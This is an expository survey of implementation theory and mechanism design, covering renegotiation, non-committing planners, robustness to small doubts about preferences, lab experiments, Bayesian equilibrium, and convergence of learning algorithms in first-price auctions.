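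Renegotiation undoes the supplier's contract. If the supplier has bought the tools, the buyer can refuse to pay 99 and bargain the price down to 50. If the supplier has not bought them, the firms will bargain to a price of 20. The supplier again gains only 30 from investing, the same as without a contract.

Maskin and Moore prove that no contract between the two firms alone can solve this problem if both are indifferent to risk. Suppose the supplier acts as though it has invested while the buyer acts as though it has not. If the supplier did invest, the buyer must not gain from this disagreement, so it must end up paying at least the price intended for a supplier that invests. If the supplier did not invest, the supplier must not gain, so it must receive no more than the price intended for one that doesn't. The messages are the same in both cases, so only renegotiation can make the payments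 differ, by at most 50 − 20 = 30. The two intended prices therefore differ by at most 30, which is too little to cover the cost of 45. In general, the supplier can recover no more than half of the value it creates for the buyer.

### Replies to the renegotiation problem

A third party who will accept money from the firms can help, even without knowing the state. Maskin and Moore propose a contract in which the supplier says whether it has invested. If it says no, the firms trade at 40. If it says yes, the buyer can either pay 100 for the component or challenge the claim. A challenge cancels the trade, and the buyer pays 65 to the third party. The firms can still bargain afterwards and trade at half the component's value.

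| | Buyer pays 100 | Buyer challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier has invested | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 50 − 65 = −15 |
| Supplier has not invested | 40 − 100 = −60 | 40 − 20 − 65 = −45 |

The table gives the buyer's gain or loss when the supplier says it has invested. The buyer challenges only if the claim is false. A supplier that has not invested therefore gets 20 by lying and 40 by telling the truth. One that has invested gets 100, or 55 after paying for the tools, so investing is worthwhile.

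The threat works because the 65 goes to the third party, and the two firms cannot bargain it back. But the third party might secretly agree to return some of it to one of them. Maskin and Sjostrom cite a 1999 result by Sjostrom which suggests this danger is manageable. With at least three players and goods to divide, a mechanism can implement a very wide range of efficient rules despite renegotiation, and its equilibria also withstand collusion, as long as the players cannot sign binding side-contracts beforehand. Sjostrom assumes that players avoid dominated messages.

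If the two firms dislike risk, they can use a lottery as the punishment instead of relying on a third party. They can renegotiate the result after the draw, but by then they have already borne the risk. This works only if the draw happens immediately, before they can agree to cancel it. Maskin and Moore disagree about whether such a lottery is practical.

Maskin and Moore also disagree about whether renegotiation should be a problem. Maskin and Tirole argued that perfectly rational people should be able to bind themselves to their original contract, since the possibility of renegotiation only limits what they can achieve. Hart and Moore rejected this view. Such a commitment would need someone to enforce it even when every party wanted to be released.

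### When the authority can change its mind

The authority that runs a mechanism may want to abandon the rules too, if it learns something from the players' messages that makes it prefer an outcome the rules don't allow. Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström (1997), in *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player*, study a planner who cannot make binding promises. The players send messages, and the planner then does whatever seems best given what she has learned.

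Maskin's energy mechanism fails if the authority is free to choose the outcome after seeing what the agents play. In state 1, Alice would like gas, but she avoids Bottom because Bob plays Left and the result would be nuclear power, which she ranks last. The authority would not pick nuclear power after seeing Bottom and Left, since it is the wrong choice in both states.

Suppose the authority thinks the two states are equally likely and would toss a coin between oil and gas if it learned nothing. Alice could tell it that the state is 2 and ask for gas, but she prefers gas to a coin toss in both states, so her request is no evidence about the state. The same is true of Bob's request for oil. So there is an equilibrium in which the authority ignores both consumers and tosses the coin.

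Baliga and colleagues find the same difficulty in an economy where people trade goods. A planner who could commit to a mechanism could offer a player a third outcome that the player wants only if the others are lying. Without commitment the offer is worthless, because the planner would never choose that outcome. However, a planner who reacts can sometimes achieve a goal that no fixed mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium. She can do so, for instance, when a player prefers the right outcome to her compromise only in the state where it is right, because the player's request for it is then believable.

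The usual reply to this objection is to take discretion away from whoever runs the mechanism. Baliga and colleagues say that in the standard theory the mechanism could be run by "a machine or by a mindless servant". Election officials are supposed to work roughly this way, counting the votes and announcing the winner whatever they think of the result. The objection is also weaker when a club or two firms write their own rules, because there may be no planner with her own goals, though renegotiation among the players is then the greater danger.

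### Rules that players would vote to replace

So far, the players have known the state when they considered breaking the rules. If each knows only their own type, they may still all want to replace the rules before using them. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) shows that this can happen even to an *incentive-efficient* rule, meaning that no other rule that gives players reason to report their types truthfully would make some types better off without making others worse off. The rule may be the best available compromise among all the types that could have occurred, but the players voting on it have particular types and may all prefer another rule.

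Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule *durable* if it can withstand any such proposal. In Legros's (1989) account, the players sign a contract before they know their types. Each player then privately learns their own type, and a mediator proposes an alternative. The players vote in secret, and the alternative replaces the contract only if everyone supports it. The contract is durable if, for every alternative, there is an equilibrium in which the players are certain to keep the contract.

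An example from Holmstrom and Myerson shows that this is a weak test. Two players each have type a or b with equal probability. Decision A gives both of them 2. Decision B gives both of them 3 if their types match and nothing if they don't. The existing rule always chooses A. The proposed rule has them report their types and chooses B if the reports match and A otherwise, so honest players would get 2.5 on average.

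Both players would gain from the change, but the existing rule is still durable. Suppose each player expects the other to vote against the new rule and, if it passed anyway, to report a type at random. Reports would then carry no information. The new rule would choose B half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5, and A the other half, for an overall average of 1.75. Since this is less than 2, both players vote to keep the existing rule.

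Legros objects that people who chose their rules before learning their types would be unlikely to choose the worse rule. He proposes a stricter test, which the existing rule in this example fails. He also points out that in practice the players, rather than a mediator, could make proposals, although his own test does not allow for this either.

Two results give the fifth premise some support. Holmstrom and Myerson prove that rules that are both efficient and durable exist. Crawford shows that under at least one set of bargaining procedures, parties who already have private information can reach the same incentive-efficient outcomes as parties who committed earlier. But these results concern players who know only their own types. They help explain why such players might keep their rules, but not why they would play a Nash equilibrium of the true state.

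## When players know each other's preferences only approximately

The constitution argument assumes that players know the state exactly. Business partners are at best nearly sure of one another's preferences, so the argument is of little practical use unless it still holds when players have small doubts. The mechanism determines whether it does. The most fragile mechanisms are those in which players move in stages instead of all at once, which economists introduced to avoid Maskin's monotonicity condition.

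### Announce, challenge, choose

In the three-stage mechanism of Moore and Repullo, one player announces their preferences. A second player then agrees or challenges the announcement by naming different preferences. After a challenge, the first player pays a fine and chooses between two options. The designer picks the options so that the first player would choose one if the announcement was true and the other if the challenger was right. The challenger receives a reward if the choice supports the challenge and pays a fine if it doesn't.

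Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, take an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A buyer and a seller want to trade an item at its value to the buyer, which is 14 if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both will see the quality, but a court will not. They agree on these rules:

1. The buyer announces high or low quality. If he says high, he pays 14 and the game ends.
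2. If he says low, the seller can accept a price of 10 or challenge him.
3. If she challenges, he pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may buy the item for 6. If he buys it, she receives both the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, she also pays 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

The table shows what each gets after a challenge, counting the item as worth the same to both.

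| True value | Buyer buys at 6 | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | buyer −1, seller 15 | buyer −2, seller −2 |
| 10 | buyer −5, seller 15 | buyer −4, seller −4 |

If the item is worth 14, a challenged buyer will buy it, because losing 1 is better than losing 2. The seller gets 15 by challenging a lie and only 10 by accepting it, so she challenges. The buyer would lose 1 by lying and break even by telling the truth. If the item is worth 10, a challenged buyer will refuse it. The seller would lose 4 by challenging, so she accepts the 10, and the buyer can safely tell the truth.

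This reasoning relies on *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they don't expect to reach. Economists call such a concept a *refinement* because it rules out some Nash equilibria. In one Nash equilibrium of this game, the buyer says low when the item is worth 14 and plans to refuse the item if challenged, which deters the seller from challenging. Subgame perfection rules this out because refusing would cost the buyer 1, so his threat is not credible.

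The price rule needs a refinement because it is not monotonic. The seller cares only about money, and trading at 10 does not fall in the buyer's ranking when the item's value rises from 10 to 14, so monotonicity would require the price to stay at 10. Moore and Repullo found that mechanisms with stages remove this obstacle almost completely. With at least three players and a good that everyone wants, such as money, a mechanism with at most three stages can implement any rule that selects a single outcome. When players value money the same way whatever the outcome, it is enough that each player's preferences are known to one other person.

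### How a small doubt undoes honest play

Now suppose the buyer and seller each see only a private, nearly always correct signal of the item's quality. Aghion and colleagues give the signals the following probabilities, where ε is small.

| True value | Both see high | Buyer high, seller low | Buyer low, seller high | Both see low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 − ε − ε² | ε | ε²/2 | ε²/2 |
| 10 | ε²/2 | ε²/2 | ε | 1 − ε − ε² |

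If ε is 0.01, the seller's signal is wrong about 1 time in 100 and the buyer's about 1 time in 10,000. Suppose the two values are equally likely at the start and the seller sees a high signal. She is then 99% sure that the item is worth 14.

If she expects the buyer to be honest and he says low, she concludes that he saw a low signal. Either the item is worth 14 and his signal is wrong, which had a probability of ½ × 0.00005, or it is worth 10 and hers is wrong, which had a probability of ½ × 0.01. The second explanation is 200 times as likely, so her confidence that the item is worth 14 falls from 99% to about 0.5%. She now expects the buyer to refuse the item if she challenges him, so she accepts the 10.

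A buyer who has seen a high signal can foresee this. He can say low, pay 10 and receive an item that is almost certainly worth 14. Honest play is therefore not an equilibrium, because the buyer can safely lie when the seller trusts him.

The players can't be honest almost all the time either. If a seller with a high signal nearly always challenged a low announcement, a buyer with a high signal would lose about 1 by lying, so he would never lie. But then a low announcement would again convince the seller that her own signal was wrong, and she would stop challenging. Aghion and colleagues prove that no sequence of equilibria approaches honest play as ε shrinks to zero.

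A different pattern of noise allows an equilibrium in which the buyer always says low and the seller never challenges. Suppose that when the signals disagree, the low one is much more likely to be right. If the seller challenged, the buyer might infer that she had seen a low signal. He would then think the item was worth only 10, even if his own signal was high, and would refuse it. The seller would lose money by challenging, so she accepts 10 even when both have seen high signals.

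The buyer's inference is strange, since a seller with a low signal has less reason to challenge. But nobody in this equilibrium expects a challenge, so the players' plans don't determine what the buyer should conclude if he sees one. Aghion and colleagues use *sequential equilibrium*, a refinement for players with private information, which requires only that such beliefs could result from very rare mistakes. Sellers with low signals might make those mistakes more often. If the buyer knew for certain that the item was worth 14, a challenge could not change his belief.

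### Why monotonicity returns

Aghion and colleagues prove that this problem extends to any staged mechanism that implements a non-monotonic rule under complete information. Some arbitrarily small doubt about the state creates a sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome, and the outcome stays wrong as the doubt vanishes.

As in Maskin's proof, if a rule is not monotonic, the plans that lead to a right outcome in some state S are also a Nash equilibrium in another state T, where that outcome is wrong. The staged mechanism excludes this equilibrium in T because the equilibrium relies on a threat that nobody would carry out there. But the threat is credible in S. If players are slightly unsure of the state, an unexpected move in T can persuade a player that the state is S, and carrying out the threat then becomes that player's best choice.

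Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, found the same limit for a refinement that involves no stages. In *undominated Nash equilibrium*, players never send a dominated message. Suppose player 1 always ranks c first, a second and b third. Player 2 ranks them a, b, c in state S and a, c, b in state T. The designer wants a in S and c in T, and uses this mechanism:

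| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Top** | a | a |
| **Player 1: Bottom** | b | c |

In state T, Top and Left form a Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome, a. If player 2 is certain that the state is T, Left is dominated, because Right gives the same outcome against Top and a better one against Bottom. This leaves only Bottom and Right, which gives c. But if player 2 thinks there is even a tiny chance that the state is S, Left is no longer dominated and the wrong equilibrium survives, because player 1 might choose Bottom only in S, where player 2 prefers b to c.

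Under complete information, mechanisms can implement almost any single-outcome rule in undominated Nash equilibrium. Chung and Ely prove that when no player is indifferent between outcomes, a designer who also requires good outcomes under nearly complete information can implement only monotonic rules. This holds for every mechanism, including those with integer games.

Plain Nash equilibrium is more robust. Suppose a finite mechanism has only good Nash equilibria under complete information. As the noise shrinks, equilibria of the noisy game can only approach Nash equilibria of the exact game, because a player who could gain by deviating in the exact game could also gain when the noise was small enough. So when the noise is small, every equilibrium of the noisy game is close to a good one. If every player would also strictly lose by deviating from a good equilibrium, they would still lose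 by deviating when there is a little noise. Aghion and colleagues show that when players value money the same way whatever the outcome, every monotonic single-outcome rule has a mechanism that meets a version of these conditions.

The constitution argument therefore holds under small doubts, but only for monotonic rules, which Nash equilibrium could already implement. The additional rules that refinements seemed to make possible depend on players knowing the state exactly. However, these are worst-case results, which show only that some small doubts prevent the additional rules from being implemented.

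### Players who are sure of their own preferences

In the examples above, players are slightly unsure of their own preferences as well as those of others. The buyer does not quite know what the item is worth to him, so he can learn about it from the seller's behaviour. Chung and Ely argue that this is realistic for many contracts, because one party's actions often determine what the other party gains. In the earlier example, the supplier knows whether it bought the tools, while the buyer may have only a good idea of how well the component will work.

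Uncertainty about one's own preferences is less realistic when people are dividing ordinary goods or voting on a familiar question. Chung and Ely show that if players know their own preferences for certain, a message that is dominated under complete information remains dominated when players become unsure of other people's preferences. In their two-player mechanism, player 2 would know that c was better than b and would still reject Left.

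The number of stages in a staged mechanism then matters. In *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, Eccles and Wegner (2016) consider a firm that offers a worker a high or low wage, which the worker can accept or refuse. Some workers would take the low wage, while others have a better alternative elsewhere. Under complete information, the firm offers each worker the lowest wage they would accept. This rule is not monotonic, because every worker prefers the high wage.

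If workers know their own alternatives and the firm is only nearly sure of them, little changes. The firm sometimes offers a low wage to a worker with good alternatives, who refuses it, but this happens too rarely to change the firm's policy. If the firm knows a worker's alternatives better than the worker does, there is another equilibrium in which the firm always offers the high wage, because a worker would take a low offer as evidence of good alternatives elsewhere and refuse it.

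Eccles and Wegner prove that any two-stage mechanism in which two players move in turn still works when the players are certain of their own preferences but slightly unsure of each other's. The second player has nothing to learn from the first player's move and picks what they like best.

A third stage can bring the problem back. In another of their examples, a worker can settle for a low wage or ask for a high one. If the worker asks, the firm can agree or challenge, and a challenged worker must choose between two outside options. The firm gains from a challenge only if the worker is the type that would choose the option the firm prefers. If the firm assumes that anyone who asks is that type, it will challenge every request, and all workers will settle for the low wage. Moore and Repullo's mechanism has the same structure, so it can fail even when players are certain of their own preferences.

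### Staged mechanisms in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a three-stage mechanism with 348 students at the University of Melbourne. Buyers and sellers traded an item worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The buyer announced a value and, if the seller didn't challenge it, bought the item for half that amount. The seller could challenge either announcement, in which case the buyer paid a fine of 25. He could then buy the item for 75 if he had announced 70, or for 25 if he had announced 20. If he bought it, the seller received both the price and the fine. If he refused, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the item.

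Each person played 20 rounds and changed partners after every round. In ten rounds, everyone knew the item's value. This table shows what a buyer earned when the item was worth 70, if he made the better choice after a challenge.

| Buyer announces | Seller accepts | Seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (truth) | 35 | −25 |
| 20 (lie) | 60 | 20 |

Lying earns the buyer more in both columns. He does better by telling the truth only if the seller is much more likely to challenge a lie than the truth. Even if he expects her to challenge every lie, he still does better by lying if he thinks the chance that she will challenge the truth is more than one in four.

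Sellers behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. They challenged more than 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of truthful announcements. At those rates, a buyer could expect to earn more than 32 by telling the truth and less than 24 by lying. Even so, buyers lied more than 30% of the time when the item was worth 70.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues traced most of these lies to a fear that sellers would challenge the truth. In further sessions, they paid buyers to report their expectations accurately. Most of those who lied expected to earn more by lying, but so did most of those who told the truth. Lying fell sharply when the researchers barred sellers from challenging high announcements. Exact knowledge of the state was therefore not enough to prevent lying, because buyers also needed to trust sellers to respond sensibly.

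In the other ten rounds, the players were slightly unsure of the item's value. Each saw a ball from a container of 20, in which one or two balls were the wrong colour, so their signals were right 95% or 90% of the time. Buyers with high signals now announced a value of 20 more often, by 15 to 25 percentage points, and experience did not reduce these lies. In a separate test with 99% accurate signals, buyers lied about as often as with 95% accurate ones. Lying also remained common with noisy signals when sellers could not challenge a high announcement.

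This supports the theory's prediction that tiny doubts can have large effects, though the cause may differ. Both players' signals were equally accurate in the experiment, so a seller had no reason to trust the buyer's signal over her own. If players care only about money, then in the equilibrium that Aghion, Fehr and colleagues consider most plausible, buyers are honest and sellers sometimes challenge them falsely. Their theory predicts more lying only if buyers are also somewhat willing to retaliate against a challenge. Buyers became much more likely to think they could lie without being challenged, which fits the idea that noise weakens the threat of a challenge.

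Retaliation can undermine these mechanisms even without noise. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that large fines lead people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. Using data from a 2014 version of that study, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues report that people would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's wealth after such a challenge. In their own experiment, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues made retaliation cost 60 cents per dollar destroyed, so that it would be rare when the players knew the item's value.

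Retaliation is much cheaper in the theoretical example with values of 14 and 10. A buyer caught lying about a high-quality item gives up only 1 by refusing to buy it, while the seller loses 17, so the buyer pays about 6 cents for each dollar the seller loses. People like those in the 2014 data would probably refuse, and a seller who expected this would not challenge. Fehr and colleagues used a model of such behaviour to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficient trade.

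### A small preference for honesty

Some of the buyers told the truth even though they expected to lose by it, which suggests another approach. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, assume that at least one player prefers to tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. Two players each report the state. The first player's report determines the outcome, and the first player pays a large fine if the reports differ. The second player's report affects only the first player's fine, so even a slight preference for honesty makes truth-telling dominant for the second player. The first player expects this and tells the truth to avoid the fine.

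In the example with values of 14 and 10, the buyer's report of the quality could set the price, and the seller could report the quality too. A fine of 5 for disagreement would be enough to deter the buyer from lying about a high-quality item, since the lie would save only 4. The fine must go to a third party, because a seller who received it would have a reason to disagree.

This mechanism can implement any single-outcome rule, monotonic or not, as long as the designer can punish one player without affecting the other. It also works under slight uncertainty. If both signals are 99% accurate, an honest seller's report will nearly always match what the buyer saw, and the buyer still does best by telling the truth. The buyer never has to interpret a challenge, and the seller never has to decide whether to believe the buyer.

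The weak point is the assumption that the second player does not care about the first player's fine. Holden and colleagues note that the result holds for almost any change in her preferences over other outcomes, as long as she remains indifferent to the fine. But people in Fehr and colleagues' experiment were willing to pay to hurt a trading partner, and here a resentful seller could make the buyer pay a fine at no cost to herself. She would report honestly only if her preference for honesty were stronger than her resentment. The buyer would also have to trust that it was, much as buyers in Melbourne had to trust sellers not to challenge truthful reports.

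## When preferences stay private

The constitution argument does not cover most voters and traders, because they never learn one another's preferences. Early timing can still support an equilibrium prediction if players choose how they will act when they choose the rules, before they know even their own preferences. Nobody has private information at that point, so they are playing an ordinary game in which each player chooses a plan, with a message for every type they might turn out to have. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the mechanism, and players can carry it out without learning one another's types.

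### Choosing plans instead of messages

Harsanyi introduced the idea in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) to avoid an infinite regress. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on.

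Harsanyi replaced this chain of beliefs with a lottery that determines every player's type. Each player sees only their own type, but they all know the odds. The players are then uncertain about the result of a random draw rather than about which game they are playing, and game theorists already knew how to analyse games with random draws. In Part II of the same work (1968), Harsanyi showed that every Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery gives a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa.

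The two match because a plan's value before the lottery is an average over types:

value of player i's plan = Σ p(tᵢ) × (what type tᵢ expects from the message the plan assigns to it),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability of type tᵢ. A player can change the message for one type without changing it for any other. The plan is therefore best before the lottery exactly when it gives every type that can occur a message that is best for that type.

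A first-price auction shows how this works. Two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. Suppose one of them always bids half their value. If the other bids b, which need never be more than ½, they win when their rival's value is below 2b. This has probability 2b, so a bidder with value v expects to gain

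2b(v − b),

which is largest when b = v/2. With a value of 0.8, for example, a bid of 0.4 gains 0.32 on average, while bids of 0.3 and 0.5 each gain only 0.30.

Now suppose the bidder has to choose a plan β(v) before learning v. Its average gain is

∫₀¹ 2β(v)(v − β(v)) dv.

Setting β(v) = v/2 maximizes the expression inside the integral at every v, so the same plan is best. It gains ⅙ on average, compared with ⅛ for bidding a quarter of one's value. Bidders have no reason to change their plans after learning their values, so they don't need to commit in advance.

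However, this is not a Nash equilibrium of the true state. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the bids are 0.4 and 0.3. The loser would raise their bid to 0.41 and gain 0.19 if they knew the winning bid, and the winner would bid only slightly more than 0.3 if they knew the losing bid. The argument from plans therefore supports Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and a designer who chose a mechanism for its Nash equilibria in each state cannot rely on that argument.

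The argument also needs a common prior, because all the players must assign the same odds to the lottery's outcomes. This assumption is more plausible when players choose early, since nobody yet has private information that could lead them to different odds. But people with the same information can still disagree. For example, two founders of a club may have very different ideas about what its members will want in 20 years. Even if the founders agree on the odds, they must also predict one another's plans correctly.

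### What the designer has to know

A designer who relies on Bayesian Nash equilibrium usually has to know the players' beliefs as well. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that a planner could make the odds of each type common knowledge by publishing how often it has occurred in the past. This might work for an auction house with records of thousands of similar sales, but not for a town deciding whether to build its first bridge. Dasgupta and colleagues also consider describing players' beliefs as beliefs about one another's messages instead of types. The planner would then need to know more, because each mechanism has its own messages and therefore its own set of beliefs.

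*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example of how much can depend on agents' beliefs about each other. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $100 or $20 to a buyer. Each trader knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer reports the higher one, sets a price halfway between the two reports. A seller with a value of $0 expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = $30 from telling the truth. Claiming a value of $80 would bring in 0.5 × 90 = $45, so the seller lies.

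Myerson's solution makes such lies risky. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer reports $100, they trade the object for $50. If the reports are $0 and $20, the price is $20, and if they are $80 and $100, the price is $80. In these two cases, the mediator allows the trade only with probability q. When q is 5/6, a seller with a value of $0 expects $33.33 from either the truth or the lie, and so gains nothing by lying. The same is true of a buyer with a value of $100.

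This plan stops working if beliefs change slightly. If the seller thinks the chance of facing a $100 buyer is 0.6, he expects $36.67 from honesty and $40 from lying. The mediator would have to reduce q to ¾ to restore honesty. A mediator who knew nothing about the traders' beliefs would have to allow for a seller who was certain of facing a $100 buyer. That seller gets $50 by being honest and $80q by lying, so q could be no higher than ⅝.

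| Highest probability a trader might give to the other being eager to trade | Largest q that keeps traders honest | Chance of losing a worthwhile trade, if the odds are really even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5/6 | 1/12 |
| 0.6 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 3/16 |

In the last row, honesty is a dominant strategy for both traders. The mediator no longer needs to know their beliefs, but more than twice as many worthwhile trades fail as in the first row.

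In the 1980s, the economist Robert Wilson urged game theorists to rely less on common knowledge of this kind. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, objected that mechanism design assumed too much of it, and asked what a designer can achieve regardless of what players believe about one another. They compared this requirement with achieving the social choice rule in *ex post equilibrium*, where each player's message would still be best if they learned everyone's type, provided the others followed their plans. The two requirements are equivalent if the rule selects a single outcome in each state, or if players value money the same way whatever the outcome and the designer can use any payments. They can differ if the rule accepts several outcomes or the payments have to balance.

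Players have *private values* when their preferences depend only on their own types, as they do throughout this section. If honest reporting of types is an ex post equilibrium, it is a Nash equilibrium in every state. It is then also a dominant strategy, by the "almost trivial" theorem of Dasgupta and colleagues.

A designer who wants a single-outcome rule to work whatever the players believe thus faces the same impossibility results that made Nash equilibrium attractive. Ledyard (1978) wrote in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* that those results suggest it is almost impossible for any mechanism to be both efficient and compatible with individual incentives. A designer can compromise by allowing for a limited range of beliefs, as in the middle row of the table, but must then know that range.

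A designer who knows the players' beliefs exactly can still face unwanted equilibria. Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, give an example in which player 1 has type t or t′ and player 2 has only one type. The rule selects x for type t and x′ for type t′. A player 1 of type t′ is indifferent between the two outcomes, so it is an equilibrium for player 1 always to report t, although player 2 would prefer the truth. They solve this by giving player 2 an extra message that swaps the outcomes, which leaves only equilibria with the right outcomes. If player 1 always reported t, player 2 would swap the outcomes, and a player 1 of type t would then do better by reporting t′.

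They also prove a general result for at least three players with private values, none of whom is ever indifferent among all the outcomes. If reporting their types honestly is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, some mechanism makes the honest outcome the only equilibrium outcome, as long as players avoid dominated strategies. This removes the bad equilibria, but the players still need a common prior.

### Can players learn what to expect?

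People who use the same mechanism many times may not need a common prior, because they can learn from experience how others behave. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, examine the possible steady states of such learning. In their basic model, players get new types each round, drawn from a fixed probability distribution. They know their own payoffs, but not the distribution or one another's strategies. After each round, they observe something about what happened.

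Learning can stop only at a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything the player observes. The beliefs may still be wrong about things the player never sees. In a Nash equilibrium, players must be right about one another's plans, even those they have had no chance to observe.

How much repeated play rules out depends on what the players observe. If they see everyone's types after each round, they learn the true distribution of types. If they see nothing, their beliefs are never tested, and they may keep using any undominated strategy. With private values, seeing one another's actions is enough to make the self-confirming equilibria exactly the Bayesian Nash equilibria for the true distribution.

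The auction shows why agents don't need to see each other's types. After many rounds, a bidder notices that the rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and ½, so a bid of b wins with probability 2b. The bidder can then work out that the best bid is half their own value, without knowing the rival's values or even that the rival bids half of them.

Learning of this kind can also remove an equilibrium that depends on players having different priors. In one of Dekel and colleagues' examples, a lottery picks left or right with equal probability. One player sees the result and earns 1 for naming it correctly, so she always names it correctly. Two other players, who don't see the result, each choose between a certain payoff of ¾ and a gamble. The first player's gamble pays 1 if the informed player says "left" and 0 otherwise, and the second player's pays 1 if she says "right" and 0 otherwise.

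Suppose the first gambler believes the lottery picks left 90% of the time, while the second believes it picks right 90% of the time. Both know that the informed player will name the result correctly. In the Nash equilibrium with these priors, both gamble, because each expects to win 0.9. But after enough rounds, they will have heard "left" and "right" about equally often. Each then expects only ½ from gambling, so both take the safe ¾.

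The gamblers' original equilibrium requires them to be right about the informed player's plan but wrong about the lottery. It is hard to see how experience could have taught them the plan without also correcting their beliefs about the lottery. If they hear what the informed player says, they learn how often each gamble wins. If they hear nothing, both may keep gambling, but any other combination of their choices could last just as well, so learning gives no reason to predict that both will gamble.

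Dekel and colleagues conclude that only quite restrictive assumptions can justify Nash equilibrium without a common prior as the outcome where learning settles. They find special cases in which such an equilibrium survives, and accept that people may have different priors. Players might also reach an equilibrium by reasoning instead of learning, but Dekel and colleagues consider this a weak defence because there may be several equilibria and finding one can require a great deal of information.

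The results change if the lottery happens only once and the same players keep their types forever. The odds no longer matter, because players learn only about the types that the lottery picked. With private values and observed actions, the self-confirming equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the true state. Designers who use Nash equilibrium want this prediction, and it does not require any player to know another's preferences. Bidders whose values were always 0.8 and 0.6 could not go on bidding 0.4 and 0.3, because each would see the other's bid and respond.

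People who keep their types but meet new partners in each round again face a range of types, but they may learn less than people whose own types change. Suppose a player can stay out and get 0, or enter a game with a partner who always chooses L. A brave player gains from entering whatever the partner does. A timid player gains 2 from entering if the partner chooses L but loses 1 if the partner chooses R. Players see only their own payoffs. Someone who is brave in some rounds and timid in others will enter when brave, discover that partners choose L, and then enter when timid too. Someone who is always timid and expects R may stay out forever and never find out that this is a mistake.

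Learning can therefore supply the beliefs that players lack, if they see enough and the odds stay the same. It doesn't help a designer who has to choose the rules before anyone has played. Dekel and colleagues don't model how beliefs change over time, so their results identify where learning could stop but don't show that it reaches that point.

### Learning algorithms in auctions

Researchers have studied whether learning reaches equilibrium in auctions, partly because software now places bids in the first-price auctions that sell online advertising. Much of this work concerns *gradient learning*, in which a bidder repeatedly adjusts each bid slightly in the direction that would raise its expected payoff.

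The usual proofs that gradient learning converges do not apply to first-price auctions. One standard sufficient condition, the Minty condition, roughly requires that the direction of adjustment never points away from the equilibrium. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, showed that the first-price auction violates both this condition and the other main sufficient condition. Yet in their simulations, bidders reached the Bayesian Nash equilibrium from every starting point. The paper also proves that if bids always rise steadily with values, gradient learning cannot converge to any other point.

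Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, considered a much broader class of *no-regret* algorithms. In the long run, such an algorithm does at least as well on average as any fixed rule for choosing a bid based on the bidder's value. They found that this condition is too weak to guarantee equilibrium in first-price auctions, because bidders may gain by all making the same low bid.

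Suppose there are two bidders and high values are more common than low ones, with the probability of a value below v equal to v². In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids 2v/3 and so gains at most v/3. If both bidders instead always bid 0 and a coin toss decided the winner, each would gain v/2 on average. Either could do better by bidding slightly more than 0, so this arrangement would not last. But if the bidders vary their low bids together, there may be no single bid that would have done better over the whole history, which is all that a no-regret algorithm guarantees.

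Ahunbay and Bichler ruled out such collusion in symmetric first-price auctions if lower values are always more common than higher ones, or if bids must rise strictly with values. The first condition excludes bell-shaped distributions, and they knew of no algorithm that imposes the second. Much milder conditions rule out collusion in all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids.

Gradient learning may avoid the problem because it guards against more kinds of regret. In *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) defined a narrower set of long-run outcomes to reflect this and calculated it for auctions with a limited number of possible values and bids. As they made the values and bids more finely spaced, the set often shrank towards the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, even for some distributions where the no-regret set stayed large.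 They regard a full theory of convergence as an open problem.

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, then proved convergence for bidders who all use the same plan. Take the earlier auction with two bidders and evenly spread values. Write α(v) for the bid that the shared plan assigns to value v, and α′(v) for how fast the bid rises with the value. Gradient learning changes the bid at the rate

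−v + (v − α(v))/α′(v).

The first term is the cost of a higher bid, which the bidder pays whenever they win, and they win with probability v. The second is the benefit of winning more often. If both bidders bid a fraction k of their values, k changes at the rate (1 − 2k)/k under this formula, so it rises when it is below ½ and falls when it is above ½.

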